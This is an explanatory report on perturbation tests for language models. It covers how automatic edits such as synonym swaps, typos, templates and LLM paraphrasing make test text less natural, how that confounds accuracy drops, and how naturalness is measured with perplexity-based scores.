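# Loss of naturalness and distribution shift in automatically perturbed test text

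## What a drop in accuracy on perturbed text can mean

A perturbation test checks whether a language model's answers depend on details of wording that are irrelevant to the question. The tester edits each item in a benchmark (a set of questions with known answers) in a way that should leave the correct answer unchanged, then runs the model on both versions. For example, if the task is to label hotel reviews as positive or negative, a program that swaps words for synonyms might change "The staff were friendly and the room was big" to "The staff were amicable and the room was sizeable," which is still positive. If accuracy across the benchmark is lower on the edited versions, testers usually conclude that the model is brittle.

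That may be right, but the synonym swap also made the review a rarer sort of text, because few hotel guests write "amicable". That rarity could itself have caused the error.

A *perturbation* is an edit to a test item that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and the edited items make up the perturbed set. *Invariance* means giving the same answer to two inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made invariance one of three standard test types for language software. The tester applies a perturbation and counts how often the prediction changes. One of their perturbations turns "thanks" into "thakns" in a tweet to an airline.

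*Validity* means that a perturbed item's original answer is still correct. An edit meant to preserve the answer can fail to do so. *Naturalness* is how much a text looks like something a person would have written in that setting, and *fluency* is the part of naturalness that concerns grammar and ordinary wording. A *distribution shift* is a difference between two collections of text in how often features occur, such as words, misspellings, sentence lengths or sizes of numbers.

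### Five explanations of a drop

The simplest explanation is that the edit changed the correct answer, so the model is marked wrong for a right answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. In a positive film review, it changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It would be reasonable to classify the edited review as negative. When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules for acceptable substitutes and screened out grammatical errors, the program's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on each of five datasets. Tighter rules also leave the program fewer words to try, so the fall does not measure the share of invalid edits, but it does show that the original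 success rates, all at 85% or above, depended heavily on lenient rules.

An edit can also make the task harder while leaving the answer key correct. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school arithmetic problems from templates, became well known for the accuracy drops it produced in 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the benchmark's problems contain systematically larger integers than the originals, which can make the arithmetic harder. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, meaning that the share of integers below a given cut-off differs between the two sets by at most 12 percentage points. They also re-tested 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only 8.

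Difficulty need not follow the size of an edit. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had mathematically trained annotators make two small changes to each of 279 competition problems, one that kept the method of solution and one that forced a harder method. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% where the method survived and 78.5% where it did not. (Both mathematics benchmarks update the answer along with the problem, so they stretch the definition of a perturbation, but an edit that preserves the answer can raise the difficulty in the same way.)

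Most of this report concerns another explanation, that the text became unnatural and the model handles unnatural text worse even though the answer and the reasoning are the same. Part of such a drop can come from a preference for one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from items in MNLI, a benchmark in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The share of items that received GPT-4o's most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65%. When they removed any constant preference by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest, the drop in accuracy shrank from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of it came from a preference for one label. Deleting nouns removes information as well as naturalness, so this test does not isolate the effect of unnatural text.

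A drop can also mean that memorisation inflated the original score. If the benchmark was in the model's training data, the model may recall the answer to an original item, and a small edit can break the recall. One sign of this is a drop concentrated in items that were probably in the training data. Huang and colleagues drew problems from the training and test portions of a public dataset and found that the losses on edits that left the solution method unchanged came mainly from the training portion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on problems from the training portion but rose slightly, from 24.4% to 26.1%, on those from the test portion. Oddness alone would not produce that pattern unless the edits to the training problems happened to be odder than the edits to the test problems.

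Testers usually attribute the drop to the model relying on wording that should not matter. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in airline tweets, which leaves the text ordinary, and Google's 2019 commercial sentiment model changed its prediction on 20.8% of them. Typos, which look much stranger, changed its prediction on 10.2%, so unnaturalness is a poor explanation of the larger figure.

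Reliance on irrelevant wording can also keep accuracy from dropping. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked why models still do well on MNLI after the nouns are deleted, and tested two explanations. If the models had memorised the benchmark, they should keep more of their accuracy on items from the training data. If they used shortcuts, such as treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction, they should keep more of it on items containing such words, and this advantage should disappear when those words are deleted too. Exposure to the items in training made no consistent difference. Of 80 comparisons, 7 gave a clear result, and those went in both directions. The researchers then assembled 368 new items from text too recent for any of the models to have seen. All eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues, and the advantage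 reversed when the deletion removed the words carrying the cues. A shortcut can therefore cause a drop in accuracy or hide one, depending on whether the edit removes the words it relies on.

### Validity and naturalness come apart

Whether an edit sounds natural is separate from whether it preserves the correct label. TextFooler once changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The phrase is still praise, so the item is valid, but hardly anyone would write it. By contrast, changing "the room was big" to "the room was cramped" gives a natural review with the opposite label.

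Validity also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured validity and naturalness on the same edits. They showed 378 people short reviews, some untouched and some altered by one of nine word-substitution programs, and asked them to judge the sentiment and guess whether a computer had altered the text. Readers gave the dataset's own label to 88.8% of untouched reviews and suspected 21.4% of them of being altered. For a program called Kuleshov, they gave the dataset's label to 86.8% of reviews but suspected 63.9%. For BAE, they suspected fewer, 50.6%, but gave the dataset's label to only 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between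 two labels. BAE uses a language model to propose words that fit the context, but these words can still change the meaning. Every altered text in the study had already fooled a classifier, so the sample probably over-represents invalid edits. Even so, BAE's edits looked more natural than Kuleshov's and kept the label less often, so a filter for naturalness cannot replace a check on validity.

### Which distribution?

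Researchers often call perturbed text "out-of-distribution", but the term is incomplete unless they specify the distribution. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) formally define the shift as a difference between the distribution of inputs X in the data a model learned from, P₀(X), and their distribution in the test data, P̃(X). They treat a perturbed text as a draw from a shifted distribution around the original one. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) also defines the shift relative to training data, but notes that there is little agreement on a definition. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes the data for a specific task from the much larger body of text used in pretraining, so "the training data" can refer to either.

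Three reference collections matter for perturbation tests. Comparing the perturbed text with one of them, the model's training data, helps show whether the model had a chance to learn from similar text. This comparison is the hardest of the three because most developers do not publish their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could count overlaps directly only for the OLMo models, whose training text is public.

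A drop in accuracy is a difference between original and perturbed items, so comparing the perturbed items with the original test set, which is available to anyone who runs the test, can help explain the drop. The larger integers in GSM-Symbolic are a shift from the original test set, though they may not be unusual in the training data.

The way to judge whether a failure will matter in practice is to compare the perturbed text with text that users write. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment models on airline tweets because the vendors listed social media as a use. "Thakns" is common in tweets but would be out of place in a benchmark of edited news, and a training set scraped from the web very likely contains it many times. Whether the typo is out-of-distribution therefore depends on which collection it is compared with.

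A distribution shift does not always lower accuracy. In the 2021 paper *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, a classifier trained on sentences from film reviews scored 93.8% on other film-review sentences and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, although a language model's probability scores distinguished the two collections almost perfectly. But the accuracy of a model trained on one set of sentence pairs for the entailment task fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when it was tested on another set. These models were small by present standards. The paper distinguishes background features, such as "movie" versus "book", from semantic features, which bear on the label, and a change in background features can leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

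### Splitting a ten-point drop

Suppose a model answers 90% of original items correctly and 80% of perturbed items. To divide this drop, a tester might also prepare a *control edit* for each item, a harmless edit that makes the text exactly as odd as the perturbation does but leaves the wording under test unchanged. If the model scores 83% on these, oddness alone accounts for 7 of the 10 points lost, and the particular perturbation accounts for the other 3.

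| | Natural text | Odd text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording under test unchanged | 90% (originals) | 83% (control edits) |
| Wording under test changed | no measurement | 80% (perturbed set) |

The 3 points can be read as the effect of the wording only if the two effects add, meaning that oddness lowers accuracy by 7 points whatever the wording, and the change in wording lowers it by 3 points whether or not the text is odd. The empty cell would then be 87%. But suppose a tester found a natural way to make the same change and the model scored 89%. The change in wording would then lower accuracy by 1 point in natural text and 3 in odd text, and 2 of the 10 points would arise only when both causes were present.

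The 7 points also need careful interpretation, because a control edit changes the original string. If the model had memorised that string, the control edit disrupts recall too, and the resulting loss is counted as an effect of oddness. The numbers are also small, since 3 points on 200 items is six answers.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. This is not by itself evidence of gender bias, because paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They call any such edit a compound treatment, because changing one attribute of a text also brings incidental changes in wording. Their main controls match the share of words altered, which does not ensure that the edited texts are equally natural.

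### Naturalness as a mediator

In causal terms, the oddness of perturbed text is a mediator, though many readers will call it a confounder. *The Confounder-Mediator Dilemma*, a paper on environmental health, defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. A mediator lies on the path between them. In a perturbation test, the exposure is the edit and the outcome is accuracy. Oddness does not cause the edit; the edit changes how natural the text is, which may in turn change accuracy.

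Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion from the estimate of the total effect, whereas adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect itself and leaves only the part that occurs through other paths. The 10-point drop is therefore a sound estimate of what this edit does to this model's accuracy, and it is misleading only if someone attributes all of it to the wording under test.

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, the indirect effect, through oddness, is −7 points. The reverse change restores the original wording while the text stays odd, which gains 3 points, so the total effect is −7 − 3 = −10 points. This formula holds whether or not the effects are additive, but a tester needs additivity to conclude that the wording change would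 also lower accuracy by 3 points on natural text.

Subtraction also requires that nothing else influence both the mediator and the outcome, a condition that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* sets out alongside the absence of interaction. Technical vocabulary could easily violate this condition. A synonym program tends to choose badly for technical terms, so technical items may come out odder, and they may also be harder for the model to begin with. A tester who compares accuracy on the odder and less odd perturbed items would then attribute to oddness a difference that is partly due to difficulty.

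Naturalness can be a confounder only before the edit. If the program can only edit items written in plain, common words, the naturalness of the originals partly determines which items enter the perturbed set, and it may also affect accuracy. Comparing each perturbed item with its own original, instead of with the whole benchmark, removes this confounding.

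## How automatic edits change the naturalness of text

How an automatic edit distorts a text depends largely on where the program gets its replacement. The table gives made-up examples of what five common kinds of edit might do to the hotel review from the previous section.

| Kind of edit | Possible version of "The staff were friendly and the room was big" | What becomes odd |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym from a thesaurus or embedding | The staff were amicable and the room was sizeable | Rare words, or the wrong sense of a word |
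| Masked-language-model substitution | The staff were friendly and the room was clean | Little on the surface, but the meaning changes |
| Character noise | The staff wrre friendly and the rooom was big | Spelling |
| Filled template | The waiters were friendly and the pool was big | Nothing in one item, but the set repeats one frame |
| Rewriting by a large language model | The staff were welcoming, and the room was pleasantly spacious | More polish than most guests would bother with |

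Perturbations can also be divided more finely. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM software library with 68 perturbations in 11 families, some of which only add spaces or change the layout.

### Synonyms from a thesaurus or an embedding

The simplest synonym program picks a word in the text and replaces it with a random synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The word it picks is usually common, because common words make up most of any text. But WordNet lists each synonym once, however often people use it, and most words in a dictionary are rare, so a random choice will usually replace a common word with a rarer one. For example, "large" is as common as "big", but "sizeable", "hefty" and "voluminous" are all rarer.

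In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured how much rarer substitutes are than the words they replace in two collections of film reviews, IMDb (whole reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences). They compared the natural logarithms of the words' counts in the classifier's training reviews, so a gap of 1 means that the original word is about 2.7 times as common as its substitute. When a program picked both the word and the synonym at random, the mean log-frequency fell from 7.6 to 3.4 on IMDb, a gap of 4.2 or a factor of roughly 67, and from 5.4 to 2.1 on SST-2. Three other programs, which choose substitutes for their effect on the classifier, produced gaps of 2.5 to 4.0 on IMDb and 1.9 to 3.3 on SST-2.

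Some of these substitutes never occur in the training reviews, and leaving them out reduces the gap for random swaps to 3.2 on IMDb and 1.4 on SST-2. The frequencies come only from the reviews used to train the classifier for its task, and a word missing from those reviews may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

Besides being rare, a substituted synonym can fit the wrong sense of the original word. One program in the study, PWWS, changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier's output went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. "Impertinent" is a synonym for "smart" as in a smart reply, and "odoriferous" is a synonym for "sweet" as in a sweet smell, but neither sense fits here. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 substitutions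 that PWWS made in news articles, using an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word. They found that 20.2% of the substitutes matched that sense and 75.4% matched a different sense of the word.

Other programs, including TextFooler, take their candidate replacements from an embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Opposites also occur in similar contexts, so TextFooler uses an embedding adjusted to push them apart. Chiang and Lee listed the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced. The list contained, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. Some of the remaining 27 or so may be usable, because WordNet does not list every acceptable substitute, but Chiang and Lee describe most as unrelated words.

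Filters meant to keep edits natural can introduce grammatical errors. Many programs reject a candidate whose embedding is too far from that of the original word, but "recommends" is typically closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is, so a stricter threshold favours wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee noticed many such errors in the output of Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. The grammar checker in that version misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of 0.97 errors.

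### Words predicted from the context

A masked language model is trained to fill gaps in text. A perturbation program can hide "big" in "the room was big" and replace it with one of the model's most probable words for the gap. Little in the remaining sentence indicates the hidden word, so "clean" and "small" fit as well as "large" does. Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense among the top 30 predictions of BERT, a masked model from 2018. Some programs instead leave the original word visible and take the model's alternatives for that position. This raised the average to 0.14, still below the 0.22 for embeddings. Both methods of using BERT also produced an occasional antonym, while the embedding lists contained none.

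Thesaurus programs replace a word with a synonym without considering the rest of the sentence. Masked-model programs choose a word that fits the sentence and mostly ignore the original word's meaning, so their substitutes tend to read well but are more likely to change what the sentence means. BAE, which uses a masked model, showed this pattern in the reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

Programs that edit text automatically often compare the original and edited sentences with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into numbers, and reject edits that score too low on similarity. In Chiang and Lee's tests, replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words mostly left the score above 0.80, and the programs typically set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. Such a filter would let through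 many edits that change the meaning.

People choose substitute words differently than programs do. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compares how four programs and 43 online workers replaced words in IMDb reviews to change how a classifier labelled them. The comparison covers only texts whose sentiment other readers judged unchanged.

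| Who or what chose the words | Log-frequency gap | Distance in meaning | Replaced words that carry sentiment | Substitutes that carry sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Genetic (embedding) | 1.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE (masked model) | 2.0 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| SememePSO (units of meaning) | 2.4 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler (embedding) | 2.5 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |

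A gap of 0.6 means that the original word was about 1.8 times as common as the substitute, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. The workers were also trying to mislead the classifier, so misleading it does not by itself require rare words. The programs' larger gaps more likely come from their candidate lists.

BAE's substitutes were the furthest from the original words in meaning, and few of them carried any sentiment, so BAE tended to replace opinion words with neutral ones. Its substitutes were also uncommon, even though BAE chose them to fit the context. The distance measurements are less reliable than the word frequencies, because 42% of BAE's word pairs had no entry in the embedding used to measure distance, and TextFooler and Genetic choose their substitutes from that same embedding.

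### What a search for wrong answers collects

Most of these programs make more than one swap. In the usual procedure that Chiang and Lee describe, the program ranks the words in a text by how much the model's prediction depends on them, then tries substitutes one word at a time until the model gives a wrong answer. A study of only the successful results therefore uses a selected sample.

Suppose 20 of 100 possible edits are odd, and odd edits change the model's answer 50% of the time while ordinary ones change it 10% of the time. Then 10 odd edits and 8 ordinary ones succeed, so more than half of the successful edits are odd, whereas a random sample of edits would be 20% odd. Odd edits are overrepresented only if oddness makes a wrong answer more likely. A search for successful edits also overrepresents any other property that has this effect, such as a change of meaning.

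The two studies of film reviews show no such surplus in word frequency. The cleanest comparison in Mozes and colleagues' 2020 paper is between two programs that replace randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet. One picks the synonym at random, and the other picks the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer. On IMDb their frequency gaps were 4.2 and 4.0, so the search did not lead to rarer words. Yet the accuracy of the classifier, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa (2019), fell from 93.4% to 87.3% with random synonyms and to 41.5% with selected ones. The 2022 comparison also shows no surplus, since TextFooler's gap was 2.5 in both its successful and its failed attempts.

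Across the methods in the 2022 study, Mozes and colleagues found that substitutes in successful attempts were further in meaning from the original words than those in failed attempts. The average distance was 0.58 for successful attempts and 0.53 for failed ones with TextFooler, and 0.52 and 0.44 with people, though Genetic showed no difference. So even among texts that had passed a sentiment check, the search seems to have selected for shifts in meaning more than for rare words. However, word frequency is only one aspect of naturalness, and counting single words cannot show whether a search selects for awkward combinations.

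A drop found by search also measures something different from a drop under random edits. SememePSO needs about 140,000 queries to the classifier, on average, to produce one successful IMDb example, while the human workers needed 10.9. A success after that many attempts shows that a damaging edit exists, but it is little evidence of how often edits of that kind do damage. In the 2020 study, RoBERTa lost about 6 points on IMDb and 8 on SST-2 under random swaps, even though these produced the widest frequency gaps. It lost between 26 and 54 points under the three programs that searched. Those losses were measured on an old classifier, but the frequency gaps mostly reflect the editing methods and remain relevant wherever testers still use those methods.

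Mozes and colleagues also tried restricting the programs to substitutes as common as the words they replaced. This weakened the attacks substantially, but part of the effect may come from having fewer words to try, as with Morris and colleagues' tighter rules.

### Typing errors and other character noise

Character noise misspells words without replacing them. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a program that draws a random number of typos, picks a place for each, and either replaces the letter there with a neighbour on the keyboard or doubles it. An "a" can become "q", "w", "s", "z", "x" or "aa". The program never swaps two letters, so it cannot produce a typo like "thakns". *TokSuite* (2025) includes swapped letters ("doctro" for "doctor"), deleted letters, missing spaces and errors typical of scanned documents, such as "0" for "O".

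Readers recognise most of these words at once, but a language model receives text as tokens, and a common word is often a single token. Tran points out that a typo can split a familiar word into several rare fragments, so a change that looks small to a reader can produce an unusual token sequence.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared a simple typo generator with one built to imitate human typing. The second generator produced more natural text, but text from both became less natural as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%.

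*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos and many other perturbations to eight benchmarks. Its default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more typos than most people would leave in a question. Even so, typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, by only about 2% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

Brittlebench also tests padding, which by default adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of a prompt. This leaves every word intact, though few users would put five quotation marks before a question. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging padding lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by 21.6 points, but lowered GPT-5's by only 0.8.

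Most character noise leaves the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted function words, and split or merged words, and it flagged only five as having lost information needed for the original answer. Such losses occur when the noise alters a few critical characters, such as those in "greater than" or a mathematical symbol. Edited text can remain answerable without keeping exactly the same meaning, so checking for the same meaning is a stricter test. Tran used a language model for this check, and 74% of word-level edits passed.

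### Filled templates

A person writes a one-sentence template with gaps, such as "[name] buys [number] apples at [price] each", and a program fills the gaps from lists. The resulting sentences are as fluent as the template, apart from small agreement errors such as "a apple".

If the program draws each filler independently, it may produce odd combinations, such as "Maria buys 463 apples at $57 each", which is grammatical but describes an unlikely purchase. Swapping place names in airline tweets, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, is less likely to produce odd text because almost any city fits.

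A perturbed test set can also be unusual as a whole even when each item is ordinary. It repeats the same frame many times, and its names and numbers follow the tester's lists instead of the frequencies in the original benchmark. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has larger integers than the original. A check on fluency alone would miss this kind of shift because it isn't noticeable in a single problem.

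### Rewriting by a large language model

Rewriting by a large language model tends to make text more predictable. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three commercial models to improve 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, while preserving their meaning. Van Nuenen then used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text. The original stories averaged 22.8. The average fell to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, to 20.7 after Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 21.8 after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

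Averaged over the three models, rewriting reduced contractions by 31%, made words 8.5% longer, increased commas by two-thirds and made vocabulary more varied, so the wording did not become plainer. In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". The stories also became more alike. Matching each rewrite to its source by style succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and under 2% of the other two models' rewrites, compared with 0.3% by chance.

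Larger changes in style did not come with larger drops in perplexity. GPT-5.4 changed the 13 measured style features least and lowered perplexity most, while Gemini did the opposite. This may be because longer, more varied words raise perplexity and smoother sentences lower it, so the net change depends on which kind of edit a model makes more.

These rewrites show that a text can become both more predictable and less natural, since a distressed teenager posting online seldom writes in edited prose. Benchmark questions are already edited, so paraphrasing may shift them less than rewriting shifted these stories. The style changed about as much when van Nuenen asked the models simply to rewrite the text, so the request to "improve" it was not the main cause of the changes.

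Paraphrasing an item in a perturbation test risks making it easier. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the paraphrases. The most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered scores by 1.2 points or less on average for seven of the eight main models, whereas the most damaging word-level edit lowered scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points across all eight. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrase, or that machine paraphrasing "might make queries easier for the model" by standardising the language or producing the kind of text that models prefer. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, was the exception and lost 5.7 points, so any such help did not protect every model.

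Accuracy can also stay almost the same when many individual answers change. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each tested model's answers on a set of school science questions, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but left each model's accuracy almost unchanged.

Other studies found that paraphrasing lowers scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 models did worse on machine paraphrases of MMLU questions than on the originals, 5 did about the same and 1 did better. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two small models scored lower on science questions when they were paraphrased, and suspects that the models had memorised the originals or relied on their exact wording.

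These drops could occur even if the paraphrases were easier to process, because the loss from failed recall may outweigh the gain from smoother wording. Testing paraphrases of newly written questions would remove the effect of memorisation and make any gain from smoother wording easier to see.

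## Measuring naturalness with language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text, so testers can use one to estimate how ordinary a text is. The model used for this, called the *reference model*, is usually different from the model under test. Many studies still choose GPT-2 because it is small and open. Related methods count how often a sentence's wording occurs in a corpus, or score the naturalness of program code.

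### Surprisal and perplexity

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to a token in its context:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 13.5% has a surprisal of 2 nats, and one with a probability of 0.012% has 9 nats. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report surprisal in bits, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

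The surprisals of all the tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole text. This total grows with length, so a long, ordinary review has a higher total than a short, bizarre one. *Perplexity* corrects for this by averaging over the n tokens before taking the exponential:

perplexity = exp[(1/n) × Σ surprisal(wᵢ)]

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each position.

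Averaging also makes the effect of an edit depend on the length of the text. If a synonym swap lowers one token's log probability from −2 to −9 nats and the other tokens keep theirs, the average falls by 7 nats divided by the number of tokens.

| | 10-token text | 100-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in total surprisal | 7 nats | 7 nats |
| Rise in mean surprisal | 0.7 nats | 0.07 nats |
| Perplexity is multiplied by | e^0.7 ≈ 2.01 | e^0.07 ≈ 1.07 |

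The same swap doubles the perplexity of the short text and raises that of the long one by 7%. A filter that rejects any edit raising perplexity by more than half would therefore reject the swap in a one-line review and accept it in a long one. (In practice an odd word also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so the total may rise by more or less than 7 nats.)

Typos complicate the average further because they can change the number of tokens. Suppose a 10-token text has a total surprisal of 40 nats, and a typo splits a 3-nat word into three fragments with surprisals of 9, 5 and 1. The total rises to 52, but the text now has 12 tokens, so the mean rises only from 4.0 to 4.33 and perplexity by 40%. If the new total is divided by the original 10 tokens, the mean is 5.2 and perplexity more than triples. The change in total surprisal is therefore the safer measure for character noise.

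### Pseudo-perplexity

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so a token's surprisal depends only on the words before it. A masked model such as BERT can use the words on both sides. To score a text with one, a tester hides each token in turn, records the log probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and combines the results as before:

pseudo-perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other tokens)]

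This corrects for the missing right-hand context, but the result is not a true perplexity, because the separate probabilities do not multiply to the probability of the text. Values from the two kinds of model are not comparable.

Pseudo-perplexity can also understate how odd a rare word is. If the word consists of several fragments, hiding one leaves the others visible, and these may make the hidden one easy to predict. Another problem is that programs such as BAE use a masked model to propose their edits, so scoring those edits with a similar model partly repeats a test they have already passed.

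### Correcting for word frequency

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for word frequency as well as length. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, gives the formula as

SLOR = [log P(S) − log Pᵤ(S)] / |S|

where P(S) is the probability of sentence S under the language model and |S| is its length. Pᵤ(S) is its unigram probability, which is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, regardless of context. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that SLOR is equal to the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the text before it. That is the logarithm of how many times more probable the token is in this context than in general.

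To continue the example, suppose the 10-token text starts with a log probability of −40 and a unigram log probability of −80, so its SLOR is (−40 + 80)/10 = 4.0. The swap lowers the log probability to −47. Assume the new word is 67 times rarer than the old one, which is the average for random WordNet swaps in IMDb reviews. The unigram log probability then falls by 4.2 to −84.2, and SLOR becomes (−47 + 84.2)/10 = 3.72. SLOR has fallen by 0.28 and the mean log probability by 0.7, so the new word's rarity accounts for 60% of the fall in the mean.

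Linguists who study grammar want to remove the effect of word rarity. In a perturbation test, however, rare wording is one of the main ways edits make text unnatural, and SLOR would discount much of it. The correction does help with name swaps. Hu and colleagues point out that "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store", though both are grammatical. A person could easily write either sentence, and SLOR removes much of the difference between their scores. Reporting SLOR alongside the uncorrected score shows how much of a change comes from rare words.

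SLOR also needs token frequencies. Hu and colleagues did not have access to the training data of their two models, so they estimated the frequencies from a million items in a public web corpus.

### Agreement with human ratings

Lappin reviews several studies that compare these scores with people's ratings of how acceptable a sentence is. The researchers damaged ordinary sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back. In 2017, a recurrent network scored with SLOR reached a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings. In 2020, BERT and XLNet, which both read in two directions, reached 0.70 to 0.74. The best score for those models was PenLP, which corrects for length less steeply than an average does:

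PenLP = log P(S) / [(5 + |S|)/6]^0.8

The divisor is 2.1 for a 10-token text and 9.9 for a 100-token text, so the 7-nat swap would lower PenLP by 3.4 in the short text and 0.7 in the long one. The ratio between these drops is about 5, compared with 10 for the plain average.

In a 2026 study that Lappin also describes, length-adjusted log probabilities from three open models, two of them tested in two sizes, reached rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79. Asking a model for a rating usually gave higher correlations. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, reached 0.88 when prompted and 0.72 through its log probabilities. The exception was llava-1.5, which reached 0.39 when prompted. Lappin attributes this to its not having been trained to follow prompts. A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation in ratings unexplained. All these figures concern translation errors, so they may not apply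 to synonym swaps or typos.

Text can have low perplexity without being natural, as van Nuenen's rewritten stories showed. Lappin reports a comparison of 60 human stories about film clips with stories by five models about the same clips. With Qwen3-VL as the reference model, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6, and the models' stories ranged from 3.1 to 4.3. The better target is therefore the perplexity of human writing in the same setting.

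The score also depends strongly on the reference model. The same human stories scored 11.4 with InternVL3 and 26.0 with Llama 4 Scout.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a large version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good. The scores should have been similar if perplexity measured quality, but they varied with length. Most passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, longer passages scored lower, and the scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

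Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, partly because the first tokens of any text have little context to make them predictable, and in a short text they make up much of the average. In one example, two sentences about Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 when scored separately. Averaging their surprisals, weighted by length, would give a perplexity of about 107, but the two sentences scored together had a perplexity of 61 because the first made the second easier to predict. An edit that lengthens a text can therefore lower its perplexity without making it more natural, and comparing perplexity between sets of texts of different lengths is unreliable.

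Repetition lowers perplexity too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last five tokens of each passage once, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 50. Repeating the last ten tokens twelve times lowered it to 4.8, although the result is not good writing. The added length may explain some of the drop. Padding a prompt with repeated quotation marks, as Romanou and colleagues did, could have a similar effect. After two or three quotation marks, a fourth is easy to predict, so perplexity might fall even though the prompt looks stranger.

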